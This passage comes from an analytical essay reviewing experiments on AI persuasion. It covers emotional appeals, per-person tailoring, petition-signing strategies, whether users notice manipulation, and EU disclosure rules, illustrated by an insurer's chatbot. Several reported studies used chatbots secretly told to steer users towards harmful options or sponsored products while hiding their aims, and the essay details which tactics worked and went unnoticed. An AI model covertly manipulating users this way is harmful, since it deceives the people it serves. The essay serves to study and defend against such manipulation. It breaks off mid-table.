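| Hackenburg and Margetts | One to nine personal details | Support for a policy | −1.4 points, not significant |
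| Argyle and colleagues | Traits and beliefs | Opinion on a policy | No significant gain |
| *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* | Age group, gender, politics, religiosity | Share of a bonus donated | No significant gain in one study, 2.6 points in the other |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Existing opinion and reasons, sometimes with nine other details | Opinion on a policy | 0.43 points |

The political results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments by Argyle and colleagues and by Hackenburg and Margetts could not reliably detect a true gain as small as 0.43 points.

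The generic messages also differed in quality. Matz and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a short ad, while Hackenburg and Margetts told GPT-4 that it was an expert in political persuasion and should choose its arguments, tone and style to persuade as effectively as possible. A profile can add less to a better generic message, and generic messages have improved since 2023. In a second experiment by Meguellati and colleagues, 800 people compared human-made phone ads with ads that newer models had helped to create without information about the viewer. They chose the AI ads 59 percent of the time. The researchers had picked the AI ads from several attempts, as an advertiser would.

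The evidence that better data produces larger gains is weak. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models people's own explanations of their opinions, which seem more useful for changing those opinions than age or extraversion, but the gain was still under a point. For the Rome trip, knowing a single trait was apparently enough to produce a gain. The topic may explain this difference better than the data. People visit a city for different things, such as museums or nightclubs, whereas the same argument for a policy may work best for most people.

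Hypothetical spending is also easier to change than real spending, because people who say they would pay another $117 don't have to pay it. The donation experiment used real money, but the researchers had given it to the participants, who could donate at most 10 cents.

### What a null result means for choosing an emotion

These results make it unlikely that an insurer would gain much just by giving its chatbot Ana's age, politics and personality and telling it to be persuasive. Hackenburg and Margetts left GPT-4 free to choose its arguments and tone, so it could have frightened one reader and appealed to another's pride. If it did, any benefit was too small to give the tailored messages an overall advantage.

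But GPT-4 may not have used that freedom. The researchers varied the profile but not the emotion, so GPT-4 may have tried to frighten everyone who read about sanctions on China, whatever their profile. In that case, the experiment would show that GPT-4 didn't benefit from the profiles, but not what it could have gained by choosing a different emotion for each person.

Tailoring can also weaken a message in ways that hide the benefit of a well-chosen emotion. In Xu and colleagues' first experiment, GPT-4 left out much of what a smartwatch does when it wrote for people high in openness. If it also dropped its best argument about China to suit a reader, a well-chosen emotion might not have made up for the loss. An insurer that gave everyone the same facts would avoid this problem, so choosing emotions might bring it a benefit that did not show up in these experiments.

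The profiles may also have lacked the right information. If tailoring to age, party and personality adds nothing, people may all respond best to the same emotion, or they may differ in ways these facts don't predict. For example, the best appeal may depend on a person's mood that day, which none of the profiles in the persuasion experiments recorded.

Even the average gain of 0.43 points could include larger effects on some people. Personalization might have helped everyone slightly, or it might have added 4.3 points for one person in ten and nothing for the rest. In the second case, a persuader that could identify those people would have good reason to personalize its messages to them and send everyone else the best common appeal.

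Finally, most of this evidence concerns political opinions, which new information can change. Ana may already accept that the river is likely to flood and that the policy would cover the damage, but still put off buying it. Fear might get her to buy the policy that evening even if it didn't change her opinion of flood insurance.

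## Emotional appeals by AI and letting the model choose among them

Some newer experiments measure what people do after talking to a chatbot as well as what they think, and a few also vary how emotional the chatbot's messages are. They help show whether stressing an emotion makes an AI more persuasive, and whether letting it choose its own appeals works better.

### Adding emotion to the same argument

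Chen and Eger (2025), in *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, changed the emotional force of arguments while keeping their content. They used 250 pairs of English and German arguments from parliamentary debates, an online portal and an existing research collection. Each pair had one emotional and one unemotional argument for the same side. GPT-4o rewrote the emotional argument to be calmer and the other to be more emotional. Crowdworkers compared a sample of the rewrites with the originals and rated their similarity 4.5 out of 5 on average, where 4 meant the same claims with minor differences in content.

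Readers then said which argument in each pair they found more convincing. This could show, for example, whether readers who preferred a moving speech about refugees to a dry one would still prefer it after GPT-4o had toned it down. Readers never compared an argument with its own rewritten version, because their views on whether emotion should count might have influenced their answers.

In 54 to 62 percent of cases, depending on the source, the change in emotion did not change which argument readers preferred. In parliamentary debates, stronger emotion helped an argument more often than it hurt, by about 8 percentage points. On the online portal, it helped and hurt about equally often. In the German research collection, which covers health, law, finance and politics, it hurt in 30 percent of cases and helped in 14 percent. Chen and Eger suggest that arguments on these topics often need factual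 evidence. Flood insurance may be closer to these topics than to a debate about refugees.

This is a coarse measure, since an argument can become more convincing and still lose to its rival. Some readers might also have changed their answer if they had seen the same pair twice. The study measured only how strong people's emotions were and did not distinguish between emotions such as fear and pride. Chen and Eger cite earlier work by Greschner and Klinger in which joy and pride made German arguments more convincing and anger made them less so. That work did not hold the arguments' content constant, but it suggests that an insurer should care about which emotion it stresses as well as how strongly.

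### Chatbots that ask for donations

In *Persuasion in Pixels and Prose* (Genç, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2025), 344 people talked for three minutes with a chatbot that was raising money for a fictional wildlife charity. People trusted an optimistic chatbot more than a pessimistic one, thought it more competent and felt closer to it. Of €10 in pretend money, they donated an average of €5.42 after talking to the optimistic chatbot and €4.82 after talking to the pessimistic one, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

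Before the chat, two-thirds of the participants had also seen an AI-generated picture that was either happy or distressing. Neither picture raised donations, and people who saw the distressing one gave significantly less than people who saw none.

*The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment with 360 people, which also compared emotional chatbots, which told personal stories, with rational ones, which cited statistics and research. Donations did not differ significantly between the two. Pessimistic chatbots again made people feel worse and trust the chatbot less, but this time people donated slightly more to them (p = 0.05). The difference in donations in the other experiment was also small, but in the opposite direction.

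The later experiment also shows that correlations between feelings and giving can mislead. People who felt better after the chat donated more, by about €0.52 for each point on the mood scale. Pessimistic chatbots lowered people's mood by 1.85 points, which should have reduced donations by almost €1 per person if mood itself drove giving, but donations didn't fall. An insurer would make the same mistake if it saw that frightened customers bought more policies and concluded that frightening the others would increase sales.

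These null results are fairly weak evidence that emotion makes no difference. Genç and colleagues recruited enough people to detect a medium-sized effect, but could have missed a small one. They also told the chatbots to make up realistic stories and data, so the content changed along with the tone. In a separate check, fewer than half of the people who talked to a pessimistic, rational chatbot recognized it as rational, perhaps because gloomy statistics strike people as an emotional appeal.

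### Eight strategies for getting a signature

Signing a real petition is a bigger commitment than giving away pretend money. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 adults in the UK. Language models tried to persuade them to sign petitions on issues such as child poverty, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address, which went to the petition's website. A control group talked to a model about a neutral topic such as recycling.

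In the first experiment, conversations averaging seven minutes raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points. People also donated more of a cash bonus to the organization behind the petition, by 4.9 percent of the bonus. In the second, the conversations raised signing by 19.7 points on average. This experiment compared eight strategies, each tried on about 1,000 people:

| Strategy | What the researchers told the model to do | Increase in signing (percentage points) |
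|---|---|---|
| Combined | Use any or none of the techniques below | 23.7 |
| Implementation intentions | Help the person plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Commitment escalation | Lead the person from shared values to a stated intention, then to a pledge | 20.6 |
| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy and moral outrage with vivid images and accounts of injustice | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Anticipated regret | Get the person to imagine how they would feel if they failed to act | 16.2 to 20.6 |
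| Identity labelling | Treat the person as someone who acts on their values | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Impact information | Show what one person's action can achieve | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Issue information | Give facts and evidence about the issue | 16.2 |

The overall average implies that the four strategies without an exact figure raised signing by about 19 points on average. In a conversation about flood insurance, an AI using emotional activation might describe a neighbour's children leaving their house by boat. An AI using anticipated regret might ask Ana to picture herself in a ruined kitchen after deciding against the policy.

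Both emotional strategies worked much better than a conversation about recycling, but so did all the other strategies. The experiment provides no evidence that emotional appeals are especially good at getting people to act. They may have worked slightly better than facts about the issue, but a gap of about three points between two groups of this size could be due to chance.

The choice of strategy mattered far more for people's opinions. The strategies raised support for the petitions by 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, and some had no significant effect. Issue information was among the most effective strategies for changing opinions, as in the earlier British study of 19 language models, but it produced the fewest signatures.

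Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant correlation between a strategy's effect on opinions and its effect on signing (0.18 across the eight strategies). The first experiment gave a similar result across 15 combinations of model and type of conversation (0.05). With so few data points, a moderate correlation is still possible, especially since the effects on signing are so close together that chance could easily change their order. The evidence about information is stronger. In both experiments, models tended to change opinions more in conditions where people said they had learned more (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85), but people did not tend to sign more in those conditions (−0.15 and −0.16).

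One explanation is that the conversations affected different people in different ways. Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the increase in signing came mostly from people who did. Ana is like the supporters, because she already thinks the policy is worth having but hasn't bought it. The small gains from personalization in studies of opinions may therefore be a poor guide to its effect on whether she buys, which could be larger or smaller.

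### Choosing techniques or piling them up

Under the combined strategy, the model could choose which techniques to use as the conversation went on. Signing was 7.5 points higher than with issue information, the weakest strategy, but only 2.5 points higher than with implementation intentions, the best common appeal. The 2.5-point difference could be due to chance. It may also understate the gain, because the winner's curse may have inflated the result for implementation intentions.

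Even if the gain is real, it may come from using several techniques on the same person rather than from choosing the right one for each. The combined prompt allowed the model to do this, and it probably did, since people who talked to it reported above-average levels of nearly everything the separate strategies were meant to produce, including emotion, regret and a sense of commitment. A fixed mixture of all seven techniques, used on everyone, might have worked just as well.

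That would be almost the opposite of selective salience. An insurer that copied this approach would frighten Ana, appeal to her pride and ask her to imagine her regret, all in one conversation. To test whether choosing helped, researchers could give some people the sequence of techniques the model had picked for someone else. If they signed just as often, the gain would be due to the mixture of techniques and not to choosing them for each person.

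The experiment also did not hold the facts constant while varying the emotion, because each model wrote its own messages. An instruction to be emotional can also change more than the emotion. *Mind What You Ask For* (Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2025) counted different kinds of words in arguments by 12 language models. When asked for emotional arguments, the models used more words expressing anxiety and sadness, but also more words expressing insight and certainty. They used more angry words when asked to argue rationally. Comparing "emotional" with "rational" prompts could therefore mean comparing sad messages with angry ones that also contain different facts.

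Most of the techniques in the petition experiment were not emotional appeals. If the model did choose well, it may have done so by distinguishing people who needed a plan from those who needed urging. Emotional activation combined empathy with outrage, so the results can't show whether some people responded better to empathy and others to outrage.

### Persuading with facts at high speed

When AI beats skilled people at changing opinions, most of its advantage seems to come from information. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 text conversations. AI changed opinions on British policy issues by 8.2 points more than ordinary people did, 5.6 more than the best performers from a persuasion tournament, 4.6 more than elite competitive debaters and 5.9 more than professional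 fundraisers.

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI, review their old conversations and see what the AI would have written in their place. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points. But it was writing nearly 300 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters had been writing about 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, its lead disappeared. Its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

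Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims closely predicted how much opinions changed, and did so better than the number of *accurate* claims. But information may not be the whole explanation, because people also felt less understood by the slower AI and enjoyed talking to it less. These ratings fell only about half as much as their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned.

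The experiments on opinions also can't show whether emotion would have worked better, because the researchers told every model to persuade with information. The human persuaders provide some evidence. They said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts in 71 percent of their conversations, and these were no more persuasive than the conversations based on facts. But the persuaders chose their own approach, and may have turned to stories when facts were not working.

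In a final experiment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 professional fundraisers each tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The researchers told the AI to explain what a donation achieves. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers by 7 pence. People rated the AI higher than the fundraisers on all seven techniques measured, including arousing emotion and making them anticipate regret, with the largest differences in planning and commitment. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people who feel convinced may rate everything about the conversation more highly. The researchers tested only one AI strategy, so an emotional prompt might have raised more money or less.

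### Looking for a direct test

None of the studies described so far compares emotional appeals chosen for each person with the single appeal that works best overall. Two other studies come close in different ways.

Costello and Rand had 1,952 people divide a dollar between their favourite charity and the highly rated Against Malaria Foundation. Some first talked to a language model that personalized its arguments, while others read a fixed message that a model had written. The money was real, but the personalized version was also a conversation, so any difference between the groups could come from being able to ask questions and raise objections. The researchers also did not assign particular emotions to particular people.

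The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a donation chatbot that switches among persuasive appeals, including emotional ones, as it detects changes in sentiment during a conversation. The chatbot's designers compared this with using one strategy throughout. Adjusting to sentiment is closer to choosing an emotion for each person, but systems that detect sentiment often only separate positive from negative feeling, which would not distinguish fear from resentment.

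Researchers could adapt the petition experiment into a direct test by keeping the facts the same and replacing the eight strategies with specific emotions. However, the gain may be small and therefore hard to detect. If about 40 percent of people sign, a study would need about 6,000 people in each of the two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain of 2.5 points, which is more people than in the entire second petition experiment.

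### Getting people to listen

Participants in all these experiments had agreed to take part, and in most of the experiments researchers paid them. Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that getting someone's attention is much harder than being persuasive.

Suppose a campaign invites 10,000 people to talk to its chatbot and 200 accept. If the effects match those in the petition experiment, the issue information prompt would add about 32 signatures and the combined prompt about 47. If 400 people accepted, even the issue information prompt would add about 65. Getting more people to talk to the chatbot could therefore matter more than finding the most persuasive prompt, and choosing between two emotions would probably matter even less.

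Reaching people also costs money. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, with this cost included, a campaign using AI would spend $48 to $75 for each voter it persuaded, compared with $100 using traditional methods. The saving is much smaller than the low cost of writing messages with a language model might suggest.

Campaigns may also need to reach the same people repeatedly. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, they detected no effect on a new decision about giving. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would make the effects last.

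The main reply is that many people already talk to AI without being paid. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes to discuss politics, and that campaigns reportedly use AI to exchange text messages with voters. A company that runs a popular chatbot could influence its users by deciding which positions the chatbot argues for. Small effects could add up across that many conversations, although most users aren't looking for a long argument about a policy.

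The insurer is in a similar position. Ana opened the chat herself because she was thinking about flood cover, so the insurer doesn't have to find her. She may also be close to buying already, and in the petition experiments, people who already supported the cause accounted for most of the extra signatures. The choice of words could matter more with someone like her than in a campaign that struggles to get attention.

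But a frightening message might make Ana leave the conversation, and the insurer needs her to stay. Experiments with paid participants don't reliably show whether she would leave, because the payment gives participants a reason to keep reading that Ana doesn't have.

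## Whether the person can notice

Whether Ana stays in the conversation may depend on what she notices. She might notice that the chatbot keeps stressing her fear of a flood (the *appeal*), that it stresses fear because of something it knows or guesses about her (the *selection*), or that it does nothing to encourage the pride or resentment that her situation also merits (the *omission*).

Ana could notice one of these and miss the others. She may recognize the appeal to fear from other insurance ads but assume that every customer gets it. An "adapted to you" label at the top of the chat would reveal the selection but not what the chatbot left out. If she noticed how quickly the chatbot passed over the price, she would have spotted part of the omission, but she still wouldn't know that Ben's conversation focused on pride.

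The claim that personal selection is harder to notice is about whether the person can notice what the AI left out. Most researchers have studied something closer to the appeal itself or its selection, so their results are only indirect evidence about the claim.

### Noticing is not resisting

Ana might see exactly what the chatbot is doing and still buy the policy, because the river does flood. That could be a good decision. If she dismissed her fear only because an insurer had encouraged it, she might end up without cover she needs.

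People often go along with a chatbot even when they know it is promoting something. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 frequent e-book readers chose a book from a real catalogue, and the researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. When the researchers told a chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored books, 61.2 percent of its users chose one, compared with 22.4 percent of people using a search engine that listed those books near the top. Only 22.3 percent of the persuasive chatbot's users reported noticing any bias.

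Telling people about the promotion made little difference. In another group, the researchers told people in advance that the chatbot would promote some books and labelled those books "Sponsored". In that group, 55.5 percent still chose a sponsored book, not significantly fewer than without the labels. About a third of all participants had decided to keep their book instead of taking a dollar. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, that share fell by only about 5 points among people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot, perhaps because most of those keeping their book liked it.

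People can also resist without showing that they noticed. In Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues' *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot. Its ordinary replies were mixed with ten scripted manipulative messages, such as flattery or a push towards a particular brand. Participants could click a flag on any message that seemed manipulative, but 80 percent never flagged any of the ten.

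Some participants also had a cartoon dog on the screen that warned them when software detected a manipulative message. They followed 53.7 percent of the chatbot's manipulative recommendations, compared with 71.7 percent among people who had no help. An expensive, poorly rated hotel the chatbot had promoted was chosen by 13 percent of them and by half of the people without help. Yet they flagged no more messages and reported no greater awareness of manipulation afterwards. They may have noticed more manipulation than they flagged, since someone may see no point in flagging a message the dog has already warned them about.

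Participants could dismiss these warnings with a click. Another group had to type a response to each warning before continuing, and their compliance rate was 63.0 percent, not significantly different from that of either other group. Making people think harder about a warning may therefore not make it more effective.

### The argument that personal selection hides itself

There is a plausible argument that Ana would find a personal appeal especially hard to see through. It has four premises:

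1. A fitting emotion raises no alarm, because the facts support it.
2. A message that suits a person's disposition feels like their own view.
3. Everyone gets a different conversation, so there is no shared version to compare it with.
4. An omission leaves no trace in the text.

The premises about fitting emotions and omissions apply equally to a leaflet sent to everyone. If a personal appeal is harder to see through, it must be because of the feeling of agreement or because people don't all see the same version.

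### Why a fitting emotion can still arouse suspicion

An accurate message can still make people suspicious. According to the *persuasion knowledge model*, which the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed in 1994, people learn about persuaders' aims and tactics over their lives. When they recognize a tactic, they interpret the message differently. They see a description of water coming through the floor, for example, as something an insurer says to sell policies. Ana can look at the river and confirm that her fear is warranted, but that doesn't explain why the chatbot keeps bringing it up.

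Knowing the purpose of a message can greatly reduce its effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy with facts and evidence. The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among people who received no notice, but by 6.3 points among people who had first read its instructions, which named the policy it would argue for and told it to hide its goal. People who read the instructions were more aware that someone had tried to persuade them, and reported arguing back more in their minds, than people who had seen only a label saying the content was AI-generated.

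The instruction to hide the goal may have caused some of this distrust. The researchers also revealed the chatbot's purpose, whereas Ana would have to work it out for herself.

Many people fail to notice when a chatbot is steering them, even towards something harmful. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people invented problems to discuss with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Some problems were about spending money, such as choosing a fitness tracker, and others were emotional, such as handling a conflict with a close friend. Each problem had one good solution and three harmful ones.

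The researchers used three chatbots. One tried to help, one secretly tried to steer participants towards a particular harmful option, and one had the same secret aim plus a list of manipulation strategies. All three had the participant's personality scores. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether the chatbot had been helpful and what they thought of it overall, but did not ask directly about hidden motives.

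| | Helpful chatbot | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Money problems** | | | |
| Decisions that switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| People who found the chatbot helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| People who mentioned signs of hidden influence | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| **Emotional problems** | | | |
| Decisions that switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
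| People who found the chatbot helpful | 87.2% | 86.5% | 75.6% |
| People who mentioned signs of hidden influence | 2.6% | 8.1% | 9.8% |

Most people rated the manipulative chatbots as helpful, but some became suspicious. When the problem was about money, 11 of the 38 people who talked to the manipulative chatbot with strategies mentioned signs of hidden influence, and significantly fewer people found it helpful than found the honest chatbot helpful. The strategies didn't make the chatbot more effective and may have made its manipulation easier to notice, although the difference in suspicion between the two manipulative chatbots could be due to chance. Other participants may have been suspicious without saying so.

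If people often fail to notice a push towards a harmful purchase, they might be even less likely to question a push towards sensible insurance. But Sabour and colleagues did not compare appeals to emotions that fit the situation with appeals to emotions that don't. People may also look less closely at advice about an invented problem than at advice about their own house.

### Recognizing a message aimed at oneself

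The psychologists Joseph Cesario, Heidi Grant and Tory Higgins tested something close to the premise that a matching message feels like one's own view. In *Regulatory Fit and Persuasion* (2004), they found that messages were more persuasive when their style suited how people were pursuing their goals, for example eagerly or cautiously. They proposed that the match makes people "feel right", and that people take this feeling as a sign that the message is right. When the researchers made the real source of the feeling obvious beforehand, matching messages were no longer more persuasive.

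Ana might therefore be less affected if she knew that the chatbot had chosen its appeal to suit her, but she may not be able to tell. *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* (Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people can recognize ads aimed at their own personality. It used the beauty ads from the 2017 Facebook campaign by Matz and colleagues, five for extraverts and five for introverts. One slogan for extraverts was "Love the spotlight", and one for introverts was "Beauty isn't always about being on show".

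The participants were British women aged 18 to 40. The researchers told them that the ads targeted different personality types, then asked whether each ad targeted their own. Guessing would have been right half the time. Beforehand, some participants learned or thought about extraversion, and others about an unrelated trait, how readily they engage with technology.

| What participants did before judging the ads | Unrelated trait | Extraversion |
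|---|---|---|
| Answered a questionnaire and learned their score (first experiment) | 64% correct | 90% correct |
| Read a description of the trait (second experiment) | 70% correct | 72% correct |
| Read the description and answered the questionnaire without learning their score (second experiment) | 67% correct | 83% correct |

Reading about extraversion did not help participants on its own, but answering questions about their own extraversion did. This supports the objection that people who know their own anxieties may recognize an appeal to those anxieties. If Ana had just answered ten questions about what keeps her awake at night, the passage about water rising in the dark might seem suspiciously well chosen to her.

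However, the experiment made the task much easier than it would be for Ana. Participants knew to look for targeting and knew which forms it might take. They also saw ads for both personality types, so they could compare "Love the spotlight" with its opposite. Ana sees only one conversation, and nobody has told her to look for anything. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues also did not measure whether people who recognized an ad as aimed at them found it less persuasive.

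### Warnings about matched ads

Carrella and colleagues tested whether telling people that an ad matches their personality makes it less persuasive. In three studies, British adults who were high or low in openness each rated 15 real political ads from Facebook. Ten of the ads matched their level of openness, and five of those ten carried a warning that participants had to close before continuing. In the second and third studies, the warning said that the ad appeared to be "written in a style tailored to appeal to you" and that this was probably the result of psychological microtargeting.

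The table shows how persuasive people found the ads, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Study | Non-matching ads | Matching ads with a warning | Matching ads without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (666 people) | 2.47 | 2.66 | 2.68 |
| Second (432 people) | 2.59 | 2.71 | 2.74 |
| Third (669 people) | 2.65 | 2.76 | 2.84 |

Matching ads kept most of their advantage in the first two studies, where the warnings had no significant effect. In the third study, the warnings lowered ratings by a barely significant 0.06 points. Carrella and colleagues regard any effect smaller than about 0.13 points as negligible, and the results of all three studies fell within that limit. But the advantage of matching was only 0.15 to 0.22 points, so a warning could remove more than half of it and still count as negligible. The best estimate for the third study is that the warnings removed over a third of the advantage.

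The design could also have made the warnings look less effective than they were. Everyone saw warnings on half of their matching ads, and the researchers had said that some matching ads would come without a warning, so people may have become warier of the ads without warnings too.

Carrella and colleagues suggest that some participants may have taken a warning as confirmation that an ad suited them. Ana could react the same way to "adapted to you", since customers often want a service that adapts to them. The participants also knew the researchers were using their answers to earlier surveys, so they may have objected less than they would to a company that had secretly inferred their personality.

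The warnings revealed the selection, but the researchers did not test whether people could notice it without a warning. The researchers also measured only ratings of the ads, so a warning might have made people less likely to click on or share an ad even if they still found it persuasive.

### Comparing conversations and finding the gap

Ana and Ben are neighbours, so they could compare their conversations, but they might still not notice the selection. If the insurer had sent them different leaflets, the difference would be obvious. But chats have no shared version, and people expect them to differ because they ask different questions. Even if Ana saw that her chat focused on rising water and Ben's on family, she might think that they had each brought up those subjects themselves.

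A journalist or regulator could create hundreds of imaginary customers with different profiles, have them all ask the chatbot the same questions, and check whether the emotions it stresses change with the profile. This could show that the insurer chooses emotions for each person, even if no single customer could tell.

People are most likely to notice that an appeal was selected for them when it doesn't fit. If a chatbot praised a man without children for being a good father, he would notice immediately. Donation appeals aimed at the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones, and *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* suggests that readers may have felt the message was meant for someone else. Even accurate personalization may put people off if it is too visible, as may have happened at first in the five-day study by Akbulut and colleagues.

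A persuader can reduce this risk by hiding the tailoring, as Hackenburg and Margetts did when they told GPT-4 not to mention people's personal details. People would then notice mainly the clumsy attempts, and might think they are good at spotting personalization even though they had missed the attempts that worked.

The omission may be the hardest thing to notice, because nothing in the text shows that it could have appealed to resentment. In the flood case, however, Ana can see the price comparison and might get angry about it without encouragement. If the insurer had hidden the comparison, she would have to know enough about insurance to realize that it was missing.

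People may be quite good at finding bias once they suspect it. When participants in the book experiment noticed that the persuasive chatbot was biased, about 80 percent of the books they said it had favoured were sponsored. But they could see those books on the screen, whereas to find a missing emotion, Ana would have to think of something the chatbot had never brought up.

### Which kind of noticing the studies measured

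None of these studies measured whether people notice when a message leaves out a fitting emotion. Most measured something closer to whether people notice the appeal itself, and they asked about persuasion or manipulation in general, not about a particular emotion.

| Study | What participants reported | Closest kind of noticing |
|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Whether the system favoured some books, and which ones | Appeal |
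| Poonsiriwong and colleagues | Which messages seemed manipulative | Appeal |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Whether someone had tried to persuade them | Appeal |
| Sabour and colleagues | Signs of hidden influence, if they chose to mention them | Appeal |
| Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues | Whether an ad targeted their personality | Selection |
| Carrella and colleagues | How persuasive they found each ad | None |

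Sabour and colleagues also asked people how personalized their chatbot seemed, and the three chatbots received similar ratings. This doesn't show whether people can notice selection, because all three had the participant's personality scores. To test that, the researchers would have needed a fourth chatbot without the scores.

In about 23 percent of its replies about money problems, the chatbot with strategies in that experiment also tried to draw attention away from an option's drawbacks, which is close to omission. The researchers did not ask people afterwards which drawbacks it had avoided discussing.

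Measuring whether people notice an omission is difficult because asking about it can make them notice it. If a researcher asks Ana what the chatbot left out, she may think of the unfair price for the first time. The researcher could instead record whether she raises the price during the chat, and ask about omissions only at the end. A comparison group would get the same fear appeal because it was the best single appeal to use on everyone, rather than because the system had picked it for each person. Since some people are more alert than others, the fairest comparison would include only those people in each group for whom the system would pick fear.

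If everyone in that comparison receives an identical message, the selection can't change what they notice unless they know about it. They might still be less likely to notice the omission than people the message doesn't suit. To test this, the researchers would also need to show the fear appeal to people for whom the system would have picked pride. If these people noticed the omission more often, that would support the idea that a well-matched emotion hides what is missing.

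### What a notice could reveal

EU Regulation 2024/900, which has applied in full since October 2025, already requires some notices about targeting in political advertising. As Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain, political ads must carry a label and name their sponsor. If the advertiser uses personal data to target an ad, the people who see it must also be told the main criteria and logic used to select them. A voter might learn from a notice that she is seeing an ad because she is a parent who lives near a river, but not that other people saw an ad that stressed a different emotion. The regulation doesn't cover AI chatbots or ads for non-political products such as insurance.

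One duty in the EU's AI Act concerns emotions more directly. Organizations that use emotion recognition must tell the people exposed to it how the system operates, with exceptions for detecting and investigating crime, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). This duty is in Article 50, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026). The EU has postponed other parts of the Act, but Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin to Me* notes that it left Article 50 largely untouched.

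However, the Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a person's face or voice. An insurer whose chatbot inferred Ana's fear from her typed words would therefore probably have no duty to tell her. If the chatbot listened to her voice, the duty could apply, but the insurer would only have to tell her that a system was reading her emotions, not which emotion the insurer had decided to stress. *Sensed but Not Told* recommends going further, with a permanent sign that a chatbot is using bodily data and a way to turn this off.

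Article 50 also requires companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that a prominent label of this kind had no meaningful effect on persuasion. Nearly everyone remembered seeing the label, but 98 to 99 percent of participants knew they were talking to an AI with or without it. By contrast, the notice that halved the chatbot's effect gave people new information.

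Companies have little reason to volunteer such a notice. The notice also made people think worse of the campaign behind the chatbot and support stronger penalties for the campaign. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that these notices should be binding and open to audit, because their effect could fade as people get used to them and a company could describe its aims misleadingly.

More detailed notices can appear during the conversation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 Americans asked for advice from a chatbot that secretly promoted a harmful aim, such as taking big risks with money. For about half of them, the interface labelled manipulative replies as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. These participants could click on a reply to highlight the manipulative phrase and read about the hidden aim it might serve. Their beliefs moved 78 percent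 less towards the chatbot's aim than the beliefs of people who saw no notices, and they rated its advice as more biased.

The interface could identify the chatbot's tactics because it had access to the chatbot's plan for each reply. Detecting them from the text alone was much harder. Two of the researchers agreed only moderately about which tactics appeared in 100 replies, and a language model hardly agreed with them at all. An omission would be even harder to detect, because there is no phrase to highlight. But the interface's summary of the whole conversation ended with a note on what a healthier version of the assistant would have done. Ana could learn from a similar note that an independent adviser would have talked more about the price. Smith and colleagues tested all these features together, so it isn't clear whether the summary's note helped.

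The insurer could also let Ana see the versions that other customers received, using typical messages instead of real conversations to protect their privacy. Alongside her own message about the water, she might see one about being the parent who kept the family safe. She would learn that the insurer varies the emotion and that her version had left out pride. But she would not learn that the resentment was also left out, because no customer's version encourages it. To notice that, she would need a version from someone who isn't selling the policy, such as a consumer group.

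Showing Ana the other versions could also help the insurer. If the message about pride is persuasive, she will have read two appeals instead of one and may be more likely to buy. A test of this kind of notice would therefore need to measure what people do after seeing the other versions, as well as whether they can name what their own version left out.

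## Whether choosing per person makes honest emphasis manipulative

If Ana found out that the insurer had picked fear for her because it would make her buy, she might feel manipulated, even though the river does flood and the chatbot told her nothing false. Experiments on persuasion can't settle whether she would be right. If everything a persuader says is true and every emotion it evokes is fitting, meaning that the emotion's object merits it, any remaining complaint must be about how the persuader chose which emotion to stress.

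### Three rules of choice

A persuader could choose in at least three ways:

- by merit, stressing the emotion that the situation most merits
- by what is missing, stressing a fitting emotion that this person is overlooking
- by effect, stressing the fitting emotion most likely to produce the sale or vote

Suppose a flood is the most serious danger either neighbour faces. Ana already lies awake worrying about the river, but has barely looked at the price comparison on her screen. Ben thinks a lot about his family and hardly ever about the river.

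| Rule | Ana | Ben | What the insurer has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
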